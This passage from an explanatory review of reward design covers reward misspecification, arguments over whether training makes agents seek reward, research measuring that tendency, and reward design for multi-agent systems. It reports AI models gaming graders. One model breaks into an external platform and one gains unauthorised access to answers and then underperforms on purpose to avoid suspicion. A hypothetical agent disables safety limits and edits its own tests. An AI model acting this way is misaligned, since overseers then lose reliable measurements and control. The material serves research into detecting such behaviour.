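The precision of control and the length of training mattered as well as network size. Letting the traffic agent control its acceleration more precisely left the designed reward roughly unchanged but lowered the true one. In Riverraid, larger networks did no harm, but longer training did. Both rewards rose at first, and then the true reward fell as the agent exploited an insufficient penalty for jerky movement.

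Pan and colleagues chose the errors in their rewards deliberately, so five in nine is not an estimate of how often real rewards fail. Their agents were also tiny by today's standards and learned a single task from scratch. The experiment is better evidence for the narrower claim that the same reward can work well for a weak agent and fail for a stronger one. The failures occurred even though the true and designed rewards had a strong positive correlation in most cases.

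### How much a fixed objective must contain

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* considers the limit of this trend, an agent that knows its environment and picks the policy with the highest expected designed reward. The designer fixes the reward in advance, and the reward is consequentialist, meaning it scores outcomes regardless of how the agent brought them about.

The paper starts with two examples of ignorance. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network falls over, which is useless but fairly harmless. If a superintelligent robot maximises a randomly chosen reward, it may rearrange the world to do so, which would be far worse. The paper calls performance catastrophic if its true value falls below a threshold V† somewhere between the values of these two outcomes.

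The main theorem says that, under certain assumptions, a reward that keeps such an agent at or above the threshold must satisfy:

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × D

I(r*; r̂) is the mutual information between the rewards, or roughly how many bits the designed reward contains about what the designer wants. To find p, take the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over the possible environments, and choose the outcome for which this chance is highest. D measures the gap between the threshold and q, a number slightly above the value that an optimiser with an uninformed reward achieves:

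D = V† log₂(V†/q) + (1 − V†) log₂[(1 − V†)/(1 − q)]

The factor 1/p is there because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be possible. There might be a million possible worlds, each allowing its own set of outcomes. In whichever world is real, the agent pursues the attainable outcome with the highest designed reward. For the agent to be safe on average, the reward has to rank a safe outcome highest in one world after another, which takes about D bits each time, so the reward in effect has to include a separate plan for each of the million worlds.

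For example, if V† = 0.5, q = 0.01 and p is one in a million, then D is about 2.3, and the designed reward must contain at least 2.3 million bits about the designer's preferences. A person's judgment of which of two answers is better supplies at most one bit, so this would take at least 2.3 million comparisons, which is a lot of work but not impossible.

The paper's claim that the cost is prohibitive depends on a much larger D. Its example is a coding agent for a company, where an outcome is a complete future history of prompts, data and logs that might take terabytes to specify. But with V† at 0.5, even a D of 1,000 bits requires q to be about 10⁻⁶⁰³. Safe histories might be that rare among all conceivable ones, since nearly every random string of data is gibberish, but they're presumably much less rare among histories that could really happen. The theorem rules this out by assuming that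 the designer's preferences are unrelated to what is attainable.

It also assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other, so an agent that learned one blackout was bad would have learned nothing about the next. A second theorem relaxes this by sorting outcomes into groups and letting the agent generalise perfectly within each group. The paper's argument that 1/p could remain just as large depends on assuming that the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable. But a group as broad as "the power grid keeps running and nobody gets hurt" would almost always contain something attainable, so p would be close to 1 and the multiplier would have almost no effect.

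A defender of the theorem could answer that the hard part is designing a reward that distinguishes that group. The paper describes a hypothetical coding agent that runs an energy grid and earns reward for few outages and for passing simulation tests. The agent loosens the safety limits that trigger shutdowns, which reduces outages, and then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. Every measurement looks good until the grid fails. People could prevent this trick only if they thought of it in advance.

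Language models may be another source of the missing bits. They learn from an enormous amount of human writing, much of it about what people like, fear and forbid, so a reward built on such a model starts with some of that information. It is unclear how much of it is relevant to unfamiliar situations.

The theorem doesn't apply to a reward that people keep correcting while the agent works, or to one that scores the agent's actions directly. A third theorem in the paper, Goldilocks' Law, concerns weaker optimisation, in which the agent weighs the designed reward against a penalty for departing from uninformed behaviour. Under a mild condition, some combination of reward and penalty setting will do better than uninformed behaviour alone, however few bits the reward contains. Developers already do something similar when they penalise a language model for drifting from its starting point or stop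 training early. Goldilocks' Law doesn't provide a way to find the right setting, and the sudden drops that Pan and colleagues found suggest that a developer might pass it without noticing.

This concerns an agent that actively maximises its designed reward. Developers usually train a language model and then freeze it, and the paper does not settle whether a frozen model would behave as if it were still maximising something.

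### Whether training makes an agent want reward

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that people often misunderstand the role of reward in training. Reward determines how strongly each update changes the network. It strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action, and those computations need not involve any idea of reward. The boat that circled the lagoon had learned to steer in ways that had been followed by points, without having any concept of a score.

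On this view, what an agent ends up pursuing depends on what was happening inside it when reward arrived. In a well-known experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent earned reward for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end, because it had learned to move right even though the reward was correct. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied such effects in over 100 training sequences and more than 250 unfamiliar environments, and found that salient features drive what agents pursue there.

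Turner also doubts that a capable agent would automatically try to seize control of its reward. It could learn to do this from experience only after doing it at least once. An agent that only foresees the reward may have other goals and refuse it, as a person can refuse a pleasurable drug because they don't want to become addicted.

The main reply is that training selects for whatever scores well, and aiming at the score is a good way to score well. Ajeya Cotra made a version of this argument in the 2022 essay *Without specific countermeasures*. People who rate a model's answers make mistakes, so a model that aims for high ratings will sometimes score higher than one that aims to be honest and helpful. If both kinds of reasoning appear during training, the updates favour the kind that aims for high ratings.

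Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that a goal useful in every context gets reinforced in more circumstances than one useful in only a few. As a rough illustration, suppose a habit suited to one kind of task starts with a weight of 0.1, reasoning about the grader starts with 0.000001, and each update that reinforces either one raises its weight by 20 percent. After 100 updates on one kind of task, both weights have grown by the same factor, so the habit's is still 100,000 times larger. If the 100 updates are instead split evenly across ten kinds of task, each with its own habit, every habit gets ten updates and rises to about 0.6. Reasoning about the grader, which is useful in all ten, gets all 100 updates and rises to about 83.

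This calculation assumes that both approaches work equally well and ignores how rarely a model tries some strategies. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a more careful toy model, in which enough variety in training can make reasoning about reward dominant, however unlikely it is at the start. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at four organisations, puts the qualitative argument into mathematical form. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, describes the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. The researchers also checked the framework against training runs of language models.

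Specifying the kind of agent resolves much of the dispute. Turner is right about the boat, and nothing in the definition of reinforcement learning makes an agent want reward. But a language model learns about graders, tests and reward functions from text before its reinforcement learning begins, so it can reason about them without first discovering the idea by accident. Researchers can measure whether it does.

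Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, two ideas people tend to confuse. Reward-seeking means working out what would earn high reward and acting on it. The boat hacked its reward without doing this. A model can also be reward-seeking without reward hacking, for example if it considers faking a unit test, decides that a grader would probably catch it, and writes honest code.

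Meinke considers the second model dangerous because it looks well behaved but may act differently when it expects no grader or a weak one. He cites an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI models under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had rewarded them for this during training, so Meinke concludes that they were pursuing a high score and had worked out for themselves how to get it.

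### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A reward-seeking model and one whose goal is to help behave identically as long as the grader rewards helpful behaviour. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues changed what models believed about the grader and tested whether their behaviour changed to match (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026).

They mainly studied o3, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2025. They used checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different points in training) from a run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

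Højmark and colleagues trained each checkpoint further on thousands of invented articles, memos and manuals that treated a false claim as fact. One set described an OpenAI grader that gives higher scores to code with list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python. Putting this information in the prompt would not work well, because a capable model may disbelieve it or recognise a test. The documents described only what the grader rewards. If they had shown models complying, the checkpoint might just have imitated those models.

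In early trials, models that learned what one party preferred tended to assume that others agreed, so a model that wrote more list comprehensions might have been trying to please its users. Højmark and colleagues therefore trained two copies of each model. In one copy's training documents, the grader preferred list comprehensions and users preferred ordinary loops. In the other's, the preferences were reversed. They then measured how much more often the first copy wrote comprehensions than the second. A large positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference over the users'.

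To check the method, the researchers trained separate versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with freely available weights, to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time.

The next experiment involved a moral choice. A model had promised its supervisor that it would be honest, and it could complete a coding task only by breaking that promise.

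| Checkpoint of o3 | Promise broken when the grader supposedly rewards completing the task | Promise broken when the grader supposedly rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended almost entirely on what it believed the grader wanted, and it often stated this choice in its written reasoning. The tendency to side with the grader also rose during training across 14 coding evaluations on harmless matters of style, although the strength of the trend varied. The gaps changed comparatively little when the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law, which makes it less likely that later checkpoints had simply become more responsive to any document.

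Training on reward hacking had a similar effect. A version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on tests shifted its behaviour towards the grader's supposed preference by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 points for the ordinary version.

The honesty result has limitations. Both sets of documents made the early checkpoint break its promise much less often than before, probably because they drew attention to honesty in general, so they did more than change one belief. The checkpoints also come from a single run without safety training, and the public version of o3 may have behaved differently.

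vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the work on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The training did not make Olmo a reward-seeker. It may have been too light or too narrow to produce the effect, or OpenAI's run may have been unusual. Meinke, one of the researchers behind the o3 study, writes that models now become reward-seekers fairly generally, but the failed replication is a good reason to test each model rather than assume it seeks reward.

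### Recent rates

Højmark and colleagues also collected direct evidence from several developers' models. The figures measure different things in different settings, so they can't be ranked.

| Model | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Two o3 checkpoints | Written reasoning about the grader, in tests designed to bring it out | 30–32% of transcripts |
| Two o3 checkpoints | Final actions aimed at the grader, in the same tests | 39–42% of transcripts |
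| Two o3 checkpoints | Searching for or reading the grader itself | Up to a third of attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Internal signs of grader awareness that the model didn't mention | About 5% of sampled training episodes |

In the o3 tests, final actions aimed at the grader were more common than written reasoning about it, so someone who read only the reasoning would have missed some of those actions. These high rates come from tests that make cheating attractive, so they are weak evidence of how often an ordinary user's request ends in cheating. The figure for Claude Opus 4.8 comes from Anthropic's monitoring of real training, but it measures awareness of a grader rather than cheating.

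Newer models still cheat. METR, an independent evaluator, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's secret tests. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same standard agent setup. Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos describes a model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

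### Signs during training

That last case shows that an implausibly good score is an unreliable warning sign. A better one is a score that keeps rising while results on an independent, stricter check do not. Suppose a team trains a coding agent on the tests that came with its tasks, and occasionally runs a second set of tests, written by other people, on 300 of the solutions.

| Stage of training | Pass the training tests | Pass both sets |
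|---|---|---|
| Early | 60% | 55% |
| Middle | 80% | 70% |
| Late | 95% | 68% |

The fall from 70 to 68 percent could easily be chance, since the standard error on 300 solutions is almost 3 percentage points. The gap between the columns is a much clearer sign. It grows from 5 points to 27, so more than a quarter of the late agent's apparent successes fail the stricter check. Some will be genuine attempts with a subtle bug, so somebody has to read them.

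The second check must not share the first one's blind spots. If both sets of tests run on a machine where the agent can overwrite files, both scores can rise without the agent's work getting better. The team also has to keep the second, stricter check out of training, because an agent that trains on it will start to exploit its errors too. Repeatedly choosing the checkpoint that scores best on it causes a milder version of the same problem.

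Because the drops can be sudden, a team that enlarges its network or doubles its training time should run the stricter check again, however steady the earlier results were. Pan and colleagues proposed a test for cases where nobody can measure the true reward directly. Given a trusted policy that performs moderately well, a monitor has to flag policies whose behaviour differs in a worrying way, without raising too many false alarms. In the traffic task, anyone who looks at behaviour as well as average speed can easily notice a car standing still on the side road.

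The highest-scoring attempts deserve the closest reading because optimisation favours behaviour that the reward overrates. A random sample is better for estimating how common a hack is, but it may miss a new hack that is still rare. For coding agents, logs are also useful because they can show that an agent opened or searched for the grading script, even if its final code is honest.

A drop in detected hacking is hard to interpret, because the agent may have stopped cheating or may now expect to be caught. Højmark and colleagues warn that penalising bad behaviour may only teach a reward-seeker what the graders check in particular situations. They cite an earlier experiment in which training against misbehaviour carried over much less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders. OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being tested has already affected the results of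 alignment evaluations.

A team can compare behaviour under obvious supervision with behaviour where the agent has no reason to expect any, although a capable model may recognise the second setting as a test. The team can also look inside the network. Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 represented easily hacked environments differently from others. It also found that this distinction grew during training, along with the model's unwritten reasoning about graders. When researchers suppressed the internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so at least some of that reward had depended on thinking about the grader.

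## Setting rewards for several learning agents

Almost every training run described so far had one learning agent. Many systems have several, such as delivery robots that share a lift, or language models that write code and review each other's work. The reward an agent gets for an action then depends on what the others have learned to do, so the designer has to judge all the agents' rewards by the behaviour they produce together.

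The standard model of such a system is the Markov game, also known as a stochastic game. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, writes it as a list of seven items:

⟨N, S, {Aᵢ}, T, {Rᵢ}, γ, b₀⟩

In a Markov game, S, T and γ are the states, transition function and discount factor, as in an MDP, and b₀ gives the probability of each starting state. N is the set of agents, and each agent i has its own set of actions, Aᵢ. The agents act at the same time, so the next state depends on the joint action, the combination of all their actions. Each agent also has its own reward function, Rᵢ, which also depends on the joint action. A Markov game with one agent is an ordinary MDP.

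An agent's best policy now depends on the other agents' policies. Researchers usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent gains by changing only its own. A game can have several equilibria, and some may be much worse for everyone than others. Garrido-Merchán gives an example with one state and one step, in which two agents each choose X, Y or Z and both receive the number in the table.

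| | Partner chooses X | Partner chooses Y | Partner chooses Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **X** | 10 | −20 | 0 |
| **Y** | −20 | 6 | 0 |
| **Z** | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The agents are in equilibrium whenever they make the same choice, because either would earn less by switching alone. Under the same reward function, choosing X earns an agent 10 if its partner always chooses X, but −3.33 on average if its partner chooses at random.

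### When other agents supply the reward

Liu, Singh and colleagues (2014) point out in *Optimal Rewards for Cooperative Agents* that each agent's environment includes the other agents and their learning algorithms. Saying that the environment gives an agent its reward therefore covers two things. The designer wrote the reward rule Rᵢ, but the other agents help determine which reward it produces, and they change as they learn.

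Agents can also reward each other. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020) describes a game called Escape Room, in which an agent earns 10 for leaving through a door. The door opens only if enough other agents pull a lever, and an agent loses 1 for moving. If each agent learns only from its own reward, none has an incentive to pull the lever, and none earns anything. Suppose there are two agents, and the one that leaves gives the other 2 for its help. The helper then earns 1 overall, and the agent that leaves keeps 8. To the helper, the 2 comes from the environment like any other reward. But no designer chose the amount, and the agent that leaves may lower it after learning that 1.5 is enough.

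Approval can work the same way. If one language model writes code and another decides whether to accept it, the reviewer grades the writer. If the reviewer is also learning, the writer's reward changes as the reviewer changes.

An agent can reward or punish another by choosing how to act next. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by defecting, although both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Garrido-Merchán recounts Press and Dyson's 2012 result that, when the game is repeated, a player that remembers only the previous round can enforce a fixed, extortionate ratio between its own gains and its opponent's. An opponent that learns to maximise its own reward ends up playing as the extortioner wants.

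For a single agent, asking who could change the reward was a good way to tell whether it was given or designed. With several learning agents, another agent may be among those who can change it. The designer still decides whether agents can give each other rewards, whose approval counts, and what reward the reviewer gets.

### One reward for the whole team

The simplest choice is to give every agent the team's score as its reward. All the agents then have the same goal, and a central controller that chose all their actions would face an ordinary MDP. Agents that choose separately have a harder problem, because the score doesn't show how much each agent contributed to it.

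*Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2017) gives the example of two football players who are both rewarded for the team's goals. If one becomes the better scorer, shots by the other lead to worse results on average, so the weaker player learns to stop shooting and never improves.

An agent's own effect on the team's score also becomes harder to detect as the team grows. Suppose each teammate's contribution varies independently with a standard deviation of 1, and a better choice by one agent would add 1 to the score. To measure that difference with a standard error of 0.5, the agent has to try each choice about 32 times with 4 teammates and about 800 times with 100.

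A shared reward doesn't guarantee coordination either. In the game with X, Y and Z, an agent whose partner is still exploring at random earns an average of −3.33 for X, −4.67 for Y and 1.33 for Z. Garrido-Merchán explains that two independent Q-learners that start from such estimates settle on Z, the cautious choice, and earn 4 when they could have earned 10. This happens even though the reward ranks the joint actions correctly.

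Someone also has to write the team reward. Mu, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference*, argue that this is especially hard when agents have different roles, such as robots that explore and robots that guard fixed positions. Their method gives each agent its own evaluator, which compares pairs of recordings and judges only that agent's contribution. A separate reward model learns from each evaluator's answers, and the team reward is the sum of the models' outputs. In their tests, teams trained this way did about as well as those trained on the true reward. The evaluators can be simple automated rules, so the results are weaker evidence about how well human evaluators would do. Mu and colleagues also prove that maximising the combined reward leads to a Nash equilibrium, but settling on Z is also a Nash equilibrium.

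### A reward for each agent

Individual rewards allow more choice than a team reward. *Learning Cooperative Multi-Agent Policies with Partial Reward Decoupling* (2021) points out that any team reward can be written as a set of identical individual rewards, but the reverse isn't always possible. The credit problem remains, because one agent's actions can still affect another's reward.

If each agent's reward measures only its own success, the agents may end up in a social dilemma, where everyone does what is best for themselves and the result is bad for all. Suppose ten agents decide separately whether to go to a bar or stay at home. An agent that stays at home gets a reward of 0. If x agents go, each of them gets 10 − x, so the total is x(10 − x). The total is highest, at 25, when five go. But a sixth agent would still get 4 by going, a seventh 3, and so on. The agents stop joining only when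 nine or ten are there, when the total has fallen to 9 or 0.

Better training won't help, because the agents are already maximising their rewards. The designer has to change the rewards.

### Difference rewards

A difference reward gives each agent the team's score minus the score the team would have had without that agent:

Dᵢ = G(everyone) − G(everyone except i)

With five agents at the bar, the total is 25. Without one of them it would be 4 × 6 = 24, so each has a difference reward of 1. If a sixth agent joins, the total falls from 25 to 24, and each agent's difference reward becomes −1.

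| Agents at the bar | Team score | Own enjoyment of each | Difference reward of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 6 | 3 |
| 5 | 25 | 5 | 1 |
| 6 | 24 | 4 | −1 |
| 9 | 9 | 1 | −7 |

Agents that maximise the difference reward therefore stop at five. In general, the score without agent i doesn't depend on what agent i does. So if the agent changes its action while the others keep theirs, its difference reward changes by exactly as much as the team's score, and it can't raise its own reward by lowering the team's score. Garrido-Merchán uses this argument to prove that a one-step team game has the same equilibria in pure (non-random) actions under difference rewards as under the shared score. The proof also covers a common variant that replaces the agent's action with a fixed default instead of removing the agent.

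Difference rewards also remove much of the noise that teammates add to an agent's reward. If the agents' contributions simply add up, the teammates' contributions appear in both terms of the difference and cancel, so an agent can learn its own effect from a single try.

In their 1999 technical report *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer compared these kinds of reward in a larger version of the bar problem, where each agent chose which night of the week to go. In one example with 168 agents, the best arrangement sent six agents to the bar on each of six nights and the other 132 on the overcrowded seventh. Agents with a difference-type reward found this arrangement. With a conventional individual reward, the total got worse as the agents learned. The shared reward became harder to learn from as the number of agents grew.

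The main practical difficulty is calculating what would have happened without the agent. A simulator can replay a step with one agent missing, but a step in a real warehouse can't be replayed. *Value-Decomposition Networks* makes the related objection that difference rewards can be impractical because they require knowing the state of the whole system.

They also don't help agents choose between equilibria. In the game with X, Y and Z, an agent whose partner chooses at random earns 4.67 more for Z than for X under the team reward. Subtracting a number that the agent's action can't affect leaves that gap at 4.67, so the agent is as likely to settle on Z as before.

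Difference rewards needn't add up to the team's score. In one of Garrido-Merchán's examples, three agents produce 14 together. Without the first they would produce 8, without the second 8, and without the third 11, so their difference rewards are 6, 6 and 3, which add up to 15. The surplus doesn't matter if the rewards only guide each agent's learning, but it does if they are meant to divide the 14. The Shapley value divides it exactly, by averaging each agent's contribution over every order in which the team could have assembled. Here it gives about 5.67, 5.67 and 2.67. Computing it exactly requires the team's score for every subset of agents, and the number of subsets doubles with each additional agent.

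### Reward design as mechanism design

Economists have studied a similar problem, called mechanism design, for decades. They start from the outcome they want and look for rules that produce it when every participant acts in their own interest. Garrido-Merchán argues that reward design is the same problem, with a reward function in place of the rules. With one agent, the designer needs the agent's best policy to be the desired one, while with several, the desired behaviour needs to be an equilibrium.

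Bidders' payoffs in a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auction come close to difference rewards. Suppose an auctioneer has two items, A and B. One bidder values A at 6, another values B at 5, and a third values the pair at 9 but either item alone at nothing. The auctioneer gives A to the first bidder and B to the second, for a total value of 11. Each winner pays the amount of value that the others lose because of that winner's presence. Without the first bidder, the others could have had 9, because the third would have received the pair. With the first bidder, they have only 5. The first bidder therefore pays 4 for an item worth 6 and gains 2.

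That 2 is also the total value with the first bidder, 11, minus the best total without them, 9. The bidder can't gain by misstating what the item is worth to them, for the same reason that an agent can't raise its difference reward by harming the team. However, the auction calculates the total without the bidder by reallocating the item among the others, while an ordinary difference reward keeps the other agents' actions the same.

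A road toll can use the same principle. Suppose drivers choose between a road that always takes an hour and a shorter one that takes x hours if a share x of them use it. The short road is never slower, so everyone takes it and spends an hour. If half used each road, the average would be 45 minutes. With a toll equal to x, the delay that an extra driver causes the others, drivers treat the short road as if it took 2x hours and divide equally between the two roads.

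Without the toll, self-interested drivers spend a third more time than they would under the best plan. This is the worst possible ratio for road networks whose travel times rise linearly with traffic. Garrido-Merchán notes that the same limit applies to the average behaviour of learners that do as well over time as their best fixed choice would have done. A team of individually rewarded agents may therefore fall short by this much even if its training worked well.

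The analogy with mechanism design is limited because a designer who trains agents chooses what they will want, whereas an auctioneer's bidders already have preferences and may lie about them. Lying becomes relevant again if the agents act for different owners. Liu and colleagues add that mechanism design usually assumes agents know their own preferences and can report them to a central auctioneer. A mechanism designer also assumes that the participants will find the equilibrium, which two agents stuck on Z have not done in any useful sense.

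### Shaping with several learners

Potential-based shaping leaves a single agent's best policy unchanged because the intermediate terms in the extra rewards cancel. *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) extends this result to stochastic games. If the other agents' policies are fixed, shaping changes the return of each policy agent i could follow by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so any policy that was a best response before is still one afterwards. This is true for every agent, whether or not the others also receive shaping rewards, so the set of Nash equilibria stays the same.

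However, shaping can change which equilibrium the agents reach. Devlin and Kudenko showed this with a short game for two Q-learners. The first agent's opening move leads either to a safe branch, which gives a reward of 9, or to a branch where the agents receive 10 if they choose the same action and −10 if they don't. The equilibria are to take the safe branch or to match on either of the two actions. Devlin and Kudenko ran each version 100 times.

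| Extra reward | Best outcome reached | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | Safe branch |
| Potentials that favour matching | 100% | – |
| Potentials that favour failing to match | 0% | Safe branch |

With the bad potentials, the extra rewards on each step pushed the agents towards a mismatch, but a mismatch isn't an equilibrium, so they settled on the safe branch instead. For a single Q-learner that explores enough, a bad potential only slows learning. Here it kept the agents from ever settling on the better outcome, although the loss was only 1.

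An ordinary bonus can have a worse effect. Another group of agents received bonuses of 10 for entering the matching branch and 30 for a mismatch, with nothing subtracted later. A mismatch was worth 10 + 30 − 10 = 30 and a match 10 + 10 = 20, so these agents learned to mismatch.

A designer sometimes wants to change the equilibria. If both players in a prisoner's dilemma receive the sum of their rewards, cooperation can become the only equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán recommends reporting this as a change to the problem, not as a way to speed up learning.

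### Learning a different reward for each team member

Identical rewards can also make it hard for agents to divide the work. The optimal reward problem is to find the training reward that works best for a limited learner, and Liu and colleagues extended it to teams. They still evaluate the result by the given team reward, but each agent trains on its own reward.

In the Food-Shelter game, two agents live on a small grid. Food appears at the end of one of five corridors, and a shelter breaks down with a probability of 0.3 on each step. The team earns 1 for gathering food and loses reward while the shelter is broken. The agents can't communicate. Each plans by simulating possible futures, and uses the other's past behaviour to predict its actions.

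Each agent's training reward was the team reward plus a coefficient times a bonus for visiting places it hadn't been to recently. Each agent's coefficient started at 0, and the agent adjusted it to improve the team's score. In most of 100 runs, one agent's coefficient became positive and the other's slightly negative. The first agent explored and found food, while the second stayed near the shelter and repaired it. Teams whose members learned separate coefficients did better than teams whose members had to learn the same one, and far better than teams that used the plain team reward. The advantage remained when Liu and colleagues counted the computing time spent on learning the rewards.

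Separate rewards weren't always best. In a second game, two agents had to cooperate to trap a prey in a corner, but they didn't need different roles. Learned rewards again beat the plain team reward, but a common learned reward did better than separate ones. In Food-Shelter, agents that could plan far enough ahead specialised just as well with the plain team reward. The Food-Shelter result fits Sorg's finding that a training reward different from the goal helps because the learner is limited.

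### Rewards written by a language model

A designer who adds intermediate rewards for a team has to decide how large they should be and who gets them. Urgun and Gungor (2026) studied this in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, using Overcooked, a video game in which two simulated chefs make soup. In one kitchen, a counter separates the chefs, so one has to pass ingredients across for the other to cook. A soup with three onions earns the team a reward of 20, and anything else earns nothing.

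The game's built-in shaping gives a chef a reward of 3 for putting an ingredient in the pot and 5 for picking up a cooked soup, even a worthless one. Agents trained on it delivered 407 soups in 150 episodes. All of the soups were invalid, and nearly all contained a single onion.

Urgun and Gungor had a language model repair the reward program for a team of two chefs, using measurements of which actions the current reward favoured in recorded situations. The model's first repair penalised invalid soups, and the chefs stopped delivering anything. The model then gave both chefs credit when an ingredient went into the pot, and the team's return rose to 110.7 in that trial run. A later version also credited the supplier when the cook collected a valid soup, and the return reached 128.7.

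New agents trained on the final reward had an average return of 87.2, or between four and five soups per episode. This is lower than the score in the trial run, but it is a fairer estimate because the search had picked the reward for its high score in that run. Agents trained on a handwritten reward averaged 65.6, and those trained on a reward that a language model wrote in the style of Eureka, without the measurements, averaged 65.1. With only five training runs for each reward, the advantage over the handwritten one could be chance. After twice as much training, the Eureka-style reward had almost caught up, with an average of 163.1 against 168.0.

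The stronger result is that the return depended on which chef received the credit. The handwritten reward split each bonus equally between the chefs. When the same bonuses went only to the chef who acted, the return fell from 65.6 to 0.4. The language model's reward had given the cook 4.5 and the supplier 1.5 when an ingredient went into the pot. When Urgun and Gungor gave all 6 to the cook, the return again fell to 0.4, because the supplier stopped passing ingredients. Neither change altered the team's total reward for each event, so someone who checked only the totals would have missed it.

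This applies to agents that each learn from their own reward. If the learning algorithm first adds the rewards together, how they were divided makes no difference.

### How a small error can cause a large loss

For a single agent, a reward that is wrong by at most ε on every step costs at most 2ε/(1 − γ). The same reasoning works for several agents. Let π be a Nash equilibrium under designed rewards that are each wrong by at most ε per step, and suppose agent i switches to another policy, πᵢ′, while the others keep theirs, π₋ᵢ. By its designed reward, the agent gains nothing. Its true return, Gᵢ, can differ from its designed return by at most ε/(1 − γ) before the switch and by as much again after it, so:

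Gᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) ≤ Gᵢ(π) + 2ε/(1 − γ)

So no agent could gain more than 2ε/(1 − γ) in true rewards by changing only its own policy. Game theorists call this an approximate equilibrium.

The bound for several agents is less reassuring than the single-agent bound, which compares the agent's policy with the best one available. With several agents, the bound compares the outcome only with those that one agent could reach alone, and a much better outcome may require several agents to change together.

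Suppose two agents share a resource, and each can either restrain itself or grab. They play once, and each agent's true reward is:

| | Other restrains | Other grabs |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 3 | 0 |
| **Grab** | 2.9 | 1 |

If both restrain, each gets 3, and neither gains by grabbing. If the designed reward mistakenly adds 0.2 for grabbing, an agent whose partner restrains gets 3.1 for grabbing and 3 for restraining. If its partner grabs, the agent gets 1.2 for grabbing and 0 for restraining. Grabbing is now better whatever the other agent does, so both grab and their total true reward falls from 6 to 2.

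A single learner whose partner never changed its behaviour could lose at most 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 from an error of this size. In this game it would lose at most 0.1, by taking 2.9 instead of 3. The two learners lose 4 between them because when one grabs, grabbing becomes the best response for the other.

The approximate-equilibrium bound still holds, because both agents grabbing is an exact equilibrium under the true rewards too. An agent that restrained itself while the other grabbed would get 0 instead of 1. The error removed the good equilibrium, so only this worse one remains.

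The size of the error does not limit the harm it can do. If each agent received 1,000 when both showed restraint, and an agent that grabbed while the other showed restraint received 999.9, the same bonus of 0.2 would reduce the true total from 2,000 to 2.

Even under the true rewards, two agents that began by acting at random would probably learn to grab, because restraining is the better choice only if the partner restrains more than about 91 percent of the time. The mistaken bonus therefore matters most for agents that have already learned to restrain, or whose designer has found a way to get them to do so.

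The error would have been harmless if each agent had received the sum of both designed rewards, including any mistaken bonuses. Each agent would then get 6 if both restrained, 3.1 if one grabbed, and 2.4 if both grabbed, so restraining would be better whatever the other did. A shared reward makes credit harder to assign, but here it also leaves a much wider margin for mistakes.

### Installing a chosen equilibrium

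A designer can also change the rewards so that the agents have only one reasonable choice. In *The Game Changer Problem*, Han, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask how to do this with the smallest total change to a reward table when the new rewards must come from a fixed list, such as whole dollars or letter grades.

Han and colleagues show that two reward levels are enough if the agents' interests aren't strictly opposed. The designer gives each agent the higher reward for taking the action the designer wants and the lower reward for any other action, whatever the other agents do. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, three levels are necessary. The first player's reward must fall if that player leaves the chosen outcome and rise if the second player does, so the reward table needs one value below the first player's reward at that outcome and one above it. They also give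 fast algorithms for finding the smallest change to the rewards.

In the grabbing game, suppose rewards can change in steps of 0.1. When its partner grabs, an agent gets a reward of 0 for restraining and 1 for grabbing. To make restraining the better choice in every case, the designer has to reverse this comparison for each agent, which takes a change of 1.1 per agent, or 2.2 in total. Making grabbing the better choice in every case takes only 0.2 per agent, or 0.4 in total. The good outcome requires more than five times as much change as the bad one, which is another way to see why a small error was enough.

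Han and colleagues note that an attacker could use their method as well as a policymaker. They suggest that defenders watch for small changes to the rewards, since an attacker who can't make small changes unnoticed may decide the attack isn't worthwhile. For a designer, the method has the same drawback as any scheme that rewards agents only for taking the right action, because someone must already know what every agent should do. The reward table also grows exponentially with the number of agents.

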